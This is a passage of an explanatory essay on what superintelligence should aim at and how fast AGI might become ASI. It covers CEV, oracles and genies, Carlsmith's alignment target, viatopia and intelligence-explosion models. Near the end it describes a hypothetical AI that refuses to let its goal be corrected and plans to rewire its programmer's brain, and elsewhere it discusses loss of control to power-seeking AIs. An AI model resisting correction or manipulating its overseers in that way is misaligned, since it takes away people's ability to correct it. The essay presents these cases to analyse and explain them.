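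A fixed list of principles also can't grow as people's moral views do. Many Americans in 1800 considered slavery normal, and Yudkowsky suspected that some ordinary practice of ours, perhaps keeping chimpanzees in cages, will look as bad to later generations. He also asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. Telling them to write in the principles they felt sure of would be disastrous, so he would tell them to extrapolate from everybody, and he thought they would give him the same advice. A procedure that favours nobody would also give rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the machine.

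This is a strong argument against lists, but it doesn't make CEV neutral. The programmers still choose whose minds to model, how far to extrapolate and in what order to apply the conditions. Yudkowsky conceded that different starting procedures might settle on different final ones, each best by its own standard, and he was content with any that led to a good place to live. So extrapolation may well have more than one possible result, and the programmers' choices would influence which one humanity gets.

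Choosing whose wishes count is just as hard. CEV starts with the billions of people now alive and lets them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so animals, future people and any conscious AIs depend on our goodwill. Yudkowsky considered giving each individual a separate extrapolation instead, but a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, and a system guided only by the baby's own mind might turn the baby into something else. He also pointed out that a collective procedure lets people choose to hand power to individuals, whereas separate extrapolations would give them no way to redesign the arrangement together.

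Conitzer's last story shows how strange the extrapolation could become. Humans in the story can't explain physics to ants, so a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood it. The Council decides that certain ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed, and engineers build the spaceships. An ant that understood relativity would be so unlike actual ants that it's unclear whether the Council is answering a real question. Yudkowsky's rule about distance would give the Council's conclusion little weight, but then CEV offers the least positive guidance about the unfamiliar options for which people would most need it.

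The result is also hard to check. A visitor from 1800 would find much of modern America shocking, including the parts we consider moral progress, so a Last Judge's horror is poor evidence that an outcome is bad. Detailed models of people might be conscious, and Yudkowsky worried that a ban on conscious models could bias the extrapolation. Once the programmers had irrevocably started the system, only the system itself could correct its mistakes. He presented CEV as his plan for what to do if he first solved a technical problem he considered harder, that of making an AI reliably pursue the goal its programmers meant.

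### Moral rightness

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered telling the AI instead to do whatever is morally right and to use its superior intelligence to find out what that is. This is attractive mainly because a cruel majority couldn't change the answer. If torturing conscious beings is wrong, it stays wrong even if 80% of people don't mind. The designers also wouldn't have to decide whose wishes to count or how far to extrapolate them.

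The instruction works only if there are moral facts to find. Otherwise it refers to nothing, and designers would need a fallback such as CEV. Conitzer regards whether moral facts exist as one of the central questions in aligning a superintelligence. If they do, an AI far cleverer than us is more likely than we are to discover them, and people could feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But the AI must also be motivated by those facts, which greater intelligence alone does not ensure.

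People might also dislike the moral truth. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, the right action might be to convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Conitzer asks whether we would accept a moral truth that required humanity to die out gradually and leave the universe to a society of lizards. Under Bostrom's compromise, the AI would rule out everything morally impermissible and then choose the remaining option that humanity's extrapolated volition prefers. This would stop the torturers without requiring people to sacrifice themselves for the greatest possible good. It still depends on moral facts, and nobody could easily check whether the AI had got them right.

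### Answers, commands and a free hand

Bostrom also asked how much a superintelligence should do on its own initiative. An "oracle" only answers questions. A "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A "sovereign" acts in the world under a broad, open-ended mandate, without waiting for orders. CEV is usually proposed for a sovereign, since people would not be there to approve each step.

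An oracle looks safest because people decide whether to act on its answers. In Conitzer's version, humans may study freely but can help the ants only by telling them things. They eventually tell the ants where food and predators are, but many ants still die because knowing where an anteater is doesn't always help them avoid it. The humans can't explain infectious disease to the ants, who succumb to the fungus. Conitzer compares this to "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts but does not act. The story is too pessimistic about problems that people can understand once someone explains them, which may include most diseases. An oracle also increases the power of whoever gets to ask it questions.

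A genie avoids the communication problem by acting directly, but a large command leaves it with many decisions. A genie told to end malaria would have to choose between altering mosquitoes, vaccinating people and draining wetlands, and each choice has side effects. Bostrom therefore thought that the difference between a genie and a sovereign was smaller than it seems. A genie could describe the likely result and ask for confirmation before acting, but a sovereign could do that too.

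Conitzer tries out two restrictions on what the humans may do. In one story, they may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies still die as a result. In the other, they may do anything except alter a few sacred things, such as the ant hill. This keeps the ants alive, but the humans end up devoting laboratories on Mars, and then planets across the galaxy, to ant safety. The ants might have liked to spread to other planets, but they never leave Earth because moving them would violate the concept of the ant hill.

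Dropping such restrictions and rewarding results doesn't solve the problem. In another story, the humans enjoy killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants. Some ants get eaten before the humans spear the anteaters. Nobody could have warned the ants, because they have no concept of a farm.

Conitzer admits that the gap between people and AI may be narrower than the gap between people and ants. With effort and help, people might be able to follow the important decisions, especially since they have language and culture. But he doubts that people can understand everything significant, and mentions quantum physics, which still lacks a good intuitive explanation after a century. His stories are a stronger objection to a fixed restriction that has to work forever than to using an oracle or a restricted genie for a few years.

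### Safe help first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks for much less than any of these designs. In the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he starts from two goals. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means that at least some people have access to the main good things that well-directed superintelligence could do. He then separates four outcomes:

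| Outcome | Humans avoid loss of control | Someone builds superintelligent agents | People can safely use the agents' main abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing | no | either | – |
| Avoiding | yes | no | – |
| Handling | yes | yes | no |
| Solving | yes | yes | yes |

A lab that could use its superintelligence only for mathematics, in a sealed environment, would have handled the alignment problem but not solved it. It would have solved it if it could also safely ask for help with medicine, government and the design of the next AI. Solving alignment in this sense requires that people be able to get benefits such as a cure for cancer, even if they choose not to.

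Carlsmith doesn't require what he calls "complete alignment", meaning an AI that shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection, as CEV intends. He traces the demand for it to the assumptions that nobody will be able to limit what a superintelligence can do or correct it afterwards, and that rules such as "don't lie" won't restrain it. It would then pursue its long-term goals to the extreme, and if those goals were even slightly wrong, the result would be worthless. Carlsmith takes none of these steps for granted. He thinks that limits on an AI's options probably help, that rules of conduct may work much as they do in people, and that we shouldn't give up on being able to shut a system down.

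He also leaves out permanent safety, and safety for every more powerful system that someone might build later. People with safe superintelligent help can ask it about those. If it tries its hardest and can't find a safe way to build anything stronger, humans working alone wouldn't have found one either. He cares most about help with the transition itself, including safety research, government and hard ethical questions. He pictures something like a vastly more capable personal assistant, with people still trying to understand the situation and make the main decisions.

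The best thing about this target is that it is modest, so a mistake about humanity's ultimate values need not be permanent. People could still choose CEV later, with better advice. But the definition allows some very bad outcomes. A dictator who has safe access to superintelligence counts as having solved alignment. So does a careful company that succeeds just as a rival's rogue system is about to take over. Carlsmith acknowledges both cases and says solving his version of the problem is "very much not enough" to guarantee safety. The helpers must also want to keep their successors safe and correctable. And as they come to understand people's wishes better than people do, people will be more tempted to defer to them on everything.

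### A long reflection, or a good place to stop on the way

Even with safe help, people still have to decide what to do with it. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. They called this the long reflection. It resembles CEV, except that real people do the thinking. This is far slower, but people can object along the way and don't have to trust a machine's model of what they would have said.

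MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares a society at this stage to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but gets a good education, and to lost walkers who climb to higher ground to see where they are.

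MacAskill contrasts this with two alternatives. Utopians aim at a particular perfect society, and later generations have usually found their utopias repellent. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time, but superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people couldn't use that approach to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. A viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures open and help better arguments persuade people over time. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

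MacAskill's reason for not settling for a merely pleasant future comes from an earlier series. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that a near-best future is fragile and treats value as a product of factors. If there were five factors and each reached 80% of its best level, the total would be only about a third of the maximum. A free and rich society could still lose much of the possible value by, for example, mistreating digital minds. How far this applies depends on whether value does multiply, which ethicists dispute.

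Viatopia fills a gap in Carlsmith's target, since a dictatorship with an obedient superintelligence would fail MacAskill's conditions. But Forethought's list includes both a society that keeps its options open and structures that nobody can easily overturn, and these can conflict. Someone has to stop an impatient country from launching its own superintelligence during the debate, and a body strong enough to do that everywhere could be hard to remove if it went bad. Even after a long debate, people could be wiser and still disagree, and they would then have to compromise.

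Carlsmith is wary of settling too much in advance, and says "it is not for us to solve the whole future". This caution fits well with viatopia as a direction for policy, but less well with viatopia as a structure that someone sets up and locks in place.

### Superintelligence within human purposes

Microsoft says it wants people to stay in charge permanently. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and limited the size of the models it could train. After those limits ended, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, announced a team in November 2025 to pursue "humanist superintelligence". He defines this as advanced AI that will "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft’s vision for Humanist superintelligence*.

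In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an article for Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) calls for domain-specific superintelligence that brings practical benefits to billions of people, rather than a system that can improve itself endlessly and run out of control towards whatever purpose it arrives at. He says superintelligence must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

The case for this is that people could correct their mistakes. They wouldn't have to decide what humanity ultimately wants or whether there are moral facts, because they could change the instructions when they changed their minds. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay with a similar goal, imagines that developers train compliance into AI systems from the start and build it into the world around them, so that people stay in charge of something vastly more intelligent. But the essay doesn't explain how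 to bring this about, because it assumes that others have already solved the technical and political problems.

Microsoft's proposal contains two different ideas, one of specialist systems and one of a general ASI kept subordinate to humans. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the blog post that announced the team, Suleyman (2025) described superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. A system confined to medicine or battery design would not meet that description, however good it was. If Microsoft builds only specialist systems, it is offering quite an attractive alternative to ASI. If it builds a general ASI, it needs a method of control that works for every later version, and its slogan doesn't supply one. Fletcher and Khan describe AI companies' definitions of AGI as political instruments that draw attention to certain abilities and legitimise the companies'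 business models. It is reasonable to view Microsoft's promise of permanent human control with the same suspicion, since the promise is also good marketing.

In practice, a company or a government would give the orders, not humanity as a whole, so whose wishes count would depend on who controls access to the system. The servants in Conitzer's first story are also faithful and subordinate, and their colonies die. People could also lose control without any single alarming event. They might let AI make decisions where little was at stake, then more important ones, and find after some years that they could no longer take those decisions back.

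The AI might also have interests of its own. The LessWrong user who shared Suleyman's post, under the title *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, thought it was an honest attempt to deal with the future, but feared that "humans matter more than AI" could turn into a refusal to consider how we treat digital minds. Carlsmith worries that if AIs turn out to matter morally, the techniques he studies could mean confining, altering and deleting a vast number of workers who have no pay or rights. He still thinks that knowing how to prevent rogue behaviour is better than not knowing. Subordinating AIs permanently would be much harder to justify than controlling them temporarily while people find out what they are.

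### Never building it

Some people hold that nobody should ever build ASI, however good safety research becomes. This goes further than MIRI's objection to building it with anything like current methods.

The best argument for not building ASI is that a civilisation that holds off can start later if it learns something new, but one that builds a system beyond human correction can't go back. Nobody has asked the world's people for permission, and CEV would consult only a model of them. Carlsmith expects that even if no AI ever goes rogue, human abilities will become hopelessly uncompetitive and people will soon struggle to understand the choices that AIs make for them. That is a large loss for anyone who thinks a good life includes making discoveries and running one's own society. Not building ASI also avoids the choice between being ruled by digital minds and keeping them in servitude.

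Carlsmith lists other ways to get much of the benefit of superintelligence, such as narrow AI, fast systems only somewhat better than people, software copies of human brains, and biological enhancement. Where slow experiments or construction limit progress, full superintelligence might not add much. Some of these alternatives have similar dangers, though. A copied human brain that ran a thousand times faster than everyone else's wouldn't necessarily be kind, and it could also seize power.

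If humanity never builds a superintelligence, it gives up whatever only a superintelligence could have done, including protection from other threats to human survival. Every later generation would also have to keep to the decision. The argument from irreversibility supports "not yet" just as well as "never", since people can keep the option open for as long as they like. Supporters of "never" have to show that no future society, however wise and well prepared, could be right to go ahead. Even CEV leaves open whether humanity should have a superintelligence, since Yudkowsky designed it to shut itself down if humanity's considered wish was to live without it.

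## How long the passage from human level to superintelligence might take

Most purposes people have suggested for a superintelligence take time to carry out. A long reflection could last for generations, and even Carlsmith's more modest plan needs time for people to check their AI helpers before relying on them. Whether people would have that time depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence, and serious guesses range from months to decades.

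Estimating the time from AGI to ASI requires knowing how large the gap in ability is and how fast AI is improving. Researchers have fairly good data on how fast the inputs to AI are growing, but they know much less about how those inputs turn into ability. Nobody has measured the gap between AGI and ASI in the same units used to measure progress.

### Counting the inputs

Genewein and colleagues start with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. They estimate its growth from three trends:

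- A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year.
- Spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5 times a year.
- Algorithms improve so that the same computing power goes about 3 times as far each year.

Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. If the trends lasted another decade, effective compute would grow ten billion times. Small changes in the yearly figure compound, so the rounding alone lowers the ten-year total by a factor of about three. Some estimates put the gain from algorithms at 6 times a year, which would double the yearly figure.

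Spending growth looks like the hardest trend to sustain. Even if it stopped, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work by at least a factor of four each year, so a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Results that only the largest companies can afford now would then be cheap, even if the best systems never improved.

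We can't work out from this arithmetic how fast ability would grow. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same fixed amount of ability, then ability rises in a straight line while compute grows exponentially. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it rises tenfold every year. Genewein and colleagues think either could happen, or anything in between.

The answer also depends on how we measure ability. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning, and both measures are valid.

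The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used scale for AI, combines many benchmarks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure for the link between computing power and this index which implies that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. That is close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the current pace of about one 15-point step a year, the passage from AGI to ASI would take three years if it required three steps and a decade if it required ten. Nobody knows how many steps it would require, and the link between compute and the index might not hold at those levels.

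### Four pathways and their frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could run at the same time and reinforce each other. They also list seven frictions, most of which could affect more than one pathway. It is unclear whether any of these frictions would stop progress or only slow it.

Scaling means building larger models with more computing power and more data. Performance has improved quite predictably this way, but good text may run out later this decade. Training repeatedly on a model's own unfiltered output can make the next model worse. Developers might avoid this by using extra computing power to improve the output first, much as AlphaZero searched for better moves and then trained on what it found. Limited money, electricity and chips can also slow scaling. Even with enough chips, a very large system can spend much of its time moving data between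 them.

New paradigms are larger changes, such as a different kind of network or a new way of training it. They might be necessary if, for example, the present approach can't produce systems that keep learning after training. It is nearly impossible to predict when they will arrive. Lerchner's abstraction barrier would cause a separate delay, because a system that forms new concepts has to test them against the physical world. The passage to superintelligence would then go only as fast as laboratory work, however fast the system thinks.

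Groups of AIs could get round a limit on individual ability. If every AI stayed at human level but effective compute kept growing, companies could run millions of AIs and organise them in ways that people can't be organised. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the firm would need fewer layers of management. But human groups gain much of their intelligence from their members' different skills, and it is unclear how much a group of near-identical copies would gain.

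Recursive improvement could change the rate of growth itself, so it matters most to the fastest forecasts. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In the first, AI designs better AI. In the second, AI produces proofs, tools and data that later systems learn from, as human culture does. In the third, agents specialise, which frees resources for more agents and further specialisation. All three require a way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and superhuman systems are difficult to test, so the process could stall or go wrong.

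The remaining frictions are that research gets harder as a field matures, which affects recursive improvement most directly, and that people might deliberately slow the work down. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that in the first three months of 2026 at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition.

### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. To isolate the effect of software, they assume that the amount of hardware stays fixed. A simple version of their model needs two equations:

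$$A=I^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}\propto A$$

$A$ is the quality of the software, $I$ is the total amount of research done so far, and $r$ measures how much that research improves the software. In the second equation, the speed of research is proportional to the quality of the software, since better software means more or faster AI researchers.

Doubling $A$ requires the total research to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, but research also proceeds twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}/2$ times as long as the one before. This ratio is about 0.71 when $r$ is 2, so the doublings get quicker, and about 1.35 when $r$ is 0.7, so they get slower. When $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

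The table starts each case with a doubling that takes six months.

| Months taken by | $r=2$ | $r=1$ | $r=0.7$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Doubling 2 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Doubling 3 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Doubling 4 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Doubling 5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| All of the first ten | 19.8 | 60 | 321 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. This takes less than two years when $r$ is 2 and nearly 27 years when $r$ is 0.7. In the faster case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only $6/(1-0.71)$, or about 20 months. No physical system could do that, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects it. The curve could still describe the early part of the process well.

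The passage could be fast even if $r$ is low. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now takes six months to double, with humans doing most of the research. They expect that soon after AI can take over the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If this made the first doubling ten times faster, every time in the table would shrink tenfold. With $r$ at 0.7, the first five doublings would then take about six months in total, even though each doubling took longer than the last.

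### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers usually estimate $r$ from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, $r$ is 1.

Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers and conclude that software is probably improving faster than effort is growing, which would put $r$ above 1. The efficiency data behind this conclusion vary widely. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while for Go it halved every 4 months. For training language models, the best study estimates a halving time of about 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. The cost of running them has halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson use six months, a compromise between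 the two language-model figures.

Others are less sure whether $r$ is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges included values on both sides, and they warn that the data on both effort and results are very imperfect. Cunningham and colleagues use exactly 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 2.5 times a year for the early stage of training large models to 10 times a year for the whole process. If effort still tripled each year, those figures would put $r$ between about 0.8 and 2.1.

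A deeper problem is that all the data come from a period when computing power was growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. A million AI researchers with no extra chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

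Some algorithmic improvements also seem to help mainly in very large training runs. If that is generally true, a company with fixed hardware would eventually find improvements that it didn't have the chips to use. This is a serious difficulty for an intelligence explosion based on software alone, but less so if the new AI also earns the money to buy chips.

Davidson's later paper with Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), estimates how large and how fast such an explosion would be. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy, objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five AI lab employees. The reader accepted that crude guesses can be useful, but feared that the formal presentation would make them look like evidence. That warning seems fair for this whole line of work, because the equations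 help show which quantities matter but can't make up for the lack of data on them.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Thorstad

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question in 2008 on the blog they shared, before there was data on it. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution had improved brains without the evolutionary process itself improving much, and that scientists had improved their methods without being able to redesign their own brains. An AI that improved its own design would also get better at making further improvements. He expected this either to stall or to accelerate rapidly, because steady progress would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

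In the model above, that means $r$ would have to be almost exactly 1. Yudkowsky is right about the long run, but the early doublings are less sensitive to $r$. If $r$ is 1.1, the first ten doublings take about 46 months, compared with 60 when $r$ is 1. People living through them would find it hard to tell the two cases apart, and might well reach ASI before the difference became obvious.

Hanson also thought that growth could speed up enormously. Based on the shifts from foraging to farming and then to industry, he suggested that another change of that size could make the world economy double within weeks or months. But he doubted that one small team would pull ahead of everybody else. In his view, progress comes from many small innovations, most of which any team gets from others, so a project that tried to do everything alone would fall behind those that traded.

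So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected, with large companies spending vast sums and rivals often close behind. That doesn't rule out self-amplifying growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which sharing improvements can make a field of several research groups self-amplifying even when no single group is, so someone watching only one company could miss it.

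The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, a strong claim that needs strong evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, and one slow step can hold up a process no matter how fast the others get. He also points out that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

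Computer chips are a standard example of the first problem. A study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chips improving steadily takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues answer that such an increase would be easy with AI researchers. Training 18 times as many human scientists takes decades, but a company could start 18 times as many AI copies within hours by taking chips from other work. It could also wait a little over a year, until growth in effective compute let it run that many for the original price. This answer covers only the thinking part of research, and experiments would still need chips, materials and time.

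Thorstad's argument works better against a prolonged intelligence explosion than against a short burst. If a thousandfold improvement in software were enough to get from AGI to ASI, it would take only ten doublings, and the limits he describes might not be felt until after that. If ASI requires a much larger improvement, his argument is quite strong.

### How much AI helps with AI research

AI already does a good deal of AI research, though measuring how much it helps is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues collect the evidence up to September 2026:

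| Evidence | Finding | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's survey of technical workers | People report being 1.4 to 2 times as productive | They may be wrong about themselves |
| Anthropic's survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card | Staff report being about 4 times as productive | Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high |
| Anthropic's count of code per engineer | About 8 times as many lines a day in mid-2026 as in 2024 | More code is not the same as more progress |
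| Anthropic's comparison of research decisions | Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for 2025 models | Choosing well at one point is only part of running a project |
| OpenAI's internal records | The share of research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months | A rise in use does not show how much the work gained |

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the systems. An independent study in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, which is a reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed. In tests, the latest models generally do better on optimisation problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but they often fail at complex debugging.

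Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether the help is large enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that continues without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. The simple model assumed that research speeds up in proportion to software quality. That is too strong while AI does only part of the work, so they replace it with two quantities that people could measure:

$$r\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

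Here $r$ is the return to research, as before. $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much a model's score rises as algorithms improve. Its estimated value is 6.5, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional increase in research output from one more point on that index.

With $r$ at 1, the condition holds if each point adds more than about 15% to research output, so that the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency roughly double it. Cunningham and colleagues use the staff survey at Anthropic to estimate the actual gain per point. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025 and that the later 4-fold gain is real. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% a point. One doubling of efficiency would then raise research output by about half, which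 is too little to meet the condition.

They find this reassuring for now but don't rule out an acceleration soon, since the gain per point appears to be rising. The value at the end could also be higher than the average over 16 points. However, a more realistic figure for the staff's productivity would lower the estimate, as would accounting for the fact that human labour is only one part of research.

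The result also depends heavily on $r$. If the whole process of building models is becoming 10 times more efficient each year, as one estimate they cite suggests, then $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the same 9% would be enough. Their conclusion is a best guess from weak data, and it would be a mistake to treat 15% as a safety limit. They ask AI companies to publish the data that would settle the matter, such as how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour.

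Progress can also feed itself through economic loops, in which a better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next AI better. These loops are slower than changes to software because companies have to build factories and data centres, but they could keep progress accelerating if the software loop alone were too weak. Fast progress is also possible without self-sustaining acceleration, as long as companies keep adding staff and chips.

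In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record at predicting events) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI might build its successor no faster than people would.

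### Fast in some fields and slow in others

Acceleration might be limited to work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that help in the wider economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI could therefore get rapidly better at speeding up code and at mathematics but make little progress at running a school or negotiating a treaty, in which case it would not meet the definition of ASI.

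Acceleration could also come in short spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs by a factor of a hundred. The total falls only by about half, because the other process needs as much as before. Some improvements are also limited in themselves. A program that runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can at most double its speed.

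Progress in one field might spread to others. For example, an AI working only to raise benchmark scores could discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help in nearly every field. Without a discovery like that, the passage to ASI would take as long as the slowest essential ability takes to develop, and a forecast based on progress in programming would predict ASI much too early. This is one of the better reasons to expect the passage to take years rather than months.

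### The shortest possible generation

Equations like those above treat improvement as continuous, but each new AI takes time to design, train and test. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time. Ord proves that ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they have any minimum above zero, ability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each generation adds.

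Ord illustrates the idea with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and after four years the speed is infinite. In practice, building a chip factory and training a model both take time, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could reduce these times arbitrarily close to zero.

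A minimum generation time would still allow a great deal of progress. Suppose $r$ is 2, each doubling takes one generation, and no generation can take less than a month. The first six doublings take about 18 months. The pace then stops rising, but software quality keeps doubling every month, which is about 4,000-fold a year. Ord expects growth to follow roughly this pattern, speeding up as machines replace people, continuing at a high and steady rate, and finally levelling off near some limit. That limit could be well below the best intelligence that physics allows.

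Ord's analysis also weakens any forecast based on a single measurement. Whether growth runs away depends on the whole future course of the process, and a slow period can come before a fast one. A result above or below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is therefore some evidence about the next few years but can't show what will happen after that. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, since a rapid fall would be a warning sign.

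He is also cautious about one popular measure, METR's time horizon, which is based on how long a task takes a skilled person. A model could reach an infinite horizon just by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, and still be unable to learn new skills or have original ideas.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He still takes the possibility of an explosion seriously. The evidence supports that much caution. Getting from human level to superintelligence in a year or two would require high returns to research, enough chips for experiments, and progress that extended beyond work that is easy to check. None of these is known to be impossible, but the failure of any one would be enough to make the passage take a decade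 or more.

Even without an explosion, a simple speed-up could be dangerous. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster and the pace then stays constant, so that each year brings a decade of progress. Safety research and public debate might not speed up nearly as much. The gaps between rival companies would also widen more quickly. At the present growth of about 10 times a year, a company with a three-month lead has about 1.8 times the effective compute of its nearest competitor. If effective compute grew at ten times that pace, the same three-month lead would give it more than 300 times as much.

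## Whether good behaviour in a weak system will last when it is strong

If AI improves that quickly, developers will have little time to study each new system and will have to judge it largely by how weaker ones behaved. Once a system can no longer be corrected, everyone will depend on its values being sound, but nobody will have seen those values guide a system that powerful. This is why many writers regard reaching maturity as the hard step.

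### A young AI that expects to be wrong

Yudkowsky tried to plan for that growth in *Creating Friendly AI*. The obstacle, which Bostrom also described, was that an AI with a fixed goal has no motive to let anyone change that goal.

Yudkowsky's solution was an AI that treats its goals as guesses about what its makers meant, a design he called "external reference semantics". People already treat their smaller plans this way. If a woman takes a road because she thinks it leads to the station, and a local tells her it doesn't, the correction helps her because she wants to reach the station. An AI that regarded even its highest goals as possibly wrong guesses would have the same reason to welcome correction.

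Yudkowsky illustrated this with Bayes' rule. In his example, an AI is 90% sure that its programmers would find an action acceptable. It sorts 100,000 imagined cases by what the programmers would say. The table uses his figures for the cases in which the action is acceptable and invented figures for the rest.

| Programmers' response | Action acceptable | Action unacceptable | Chance that it is unacceptable |
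| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They approve | 72,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| They say nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 4.8% |
| They object | 9 | 9,000 | 99.9% |

If the programmers object to an action, the AI goes from fairly confident that the action is fine to nearly certain that it isn't. It doesn't need a separate rule to obey them, because it is trying to find out what they meant and they are the best source.

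He also showed how similar designs go wrong. A programmer tells an AI to love its parents, meaning its makers, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. When the programmer objects, the AI refuses to change its goal because doing so would lead to fewer copies. He then gives it the goal of making him satisfied with its goals, and it plans to rewire his brain so that anything will satisfy him. A better version accepts the correction in good faith, but by then it has already converted the American Midwest. Only the last version asks before it acts, because it has learned that a ten-second delay does far less harm than a mistake of that size.

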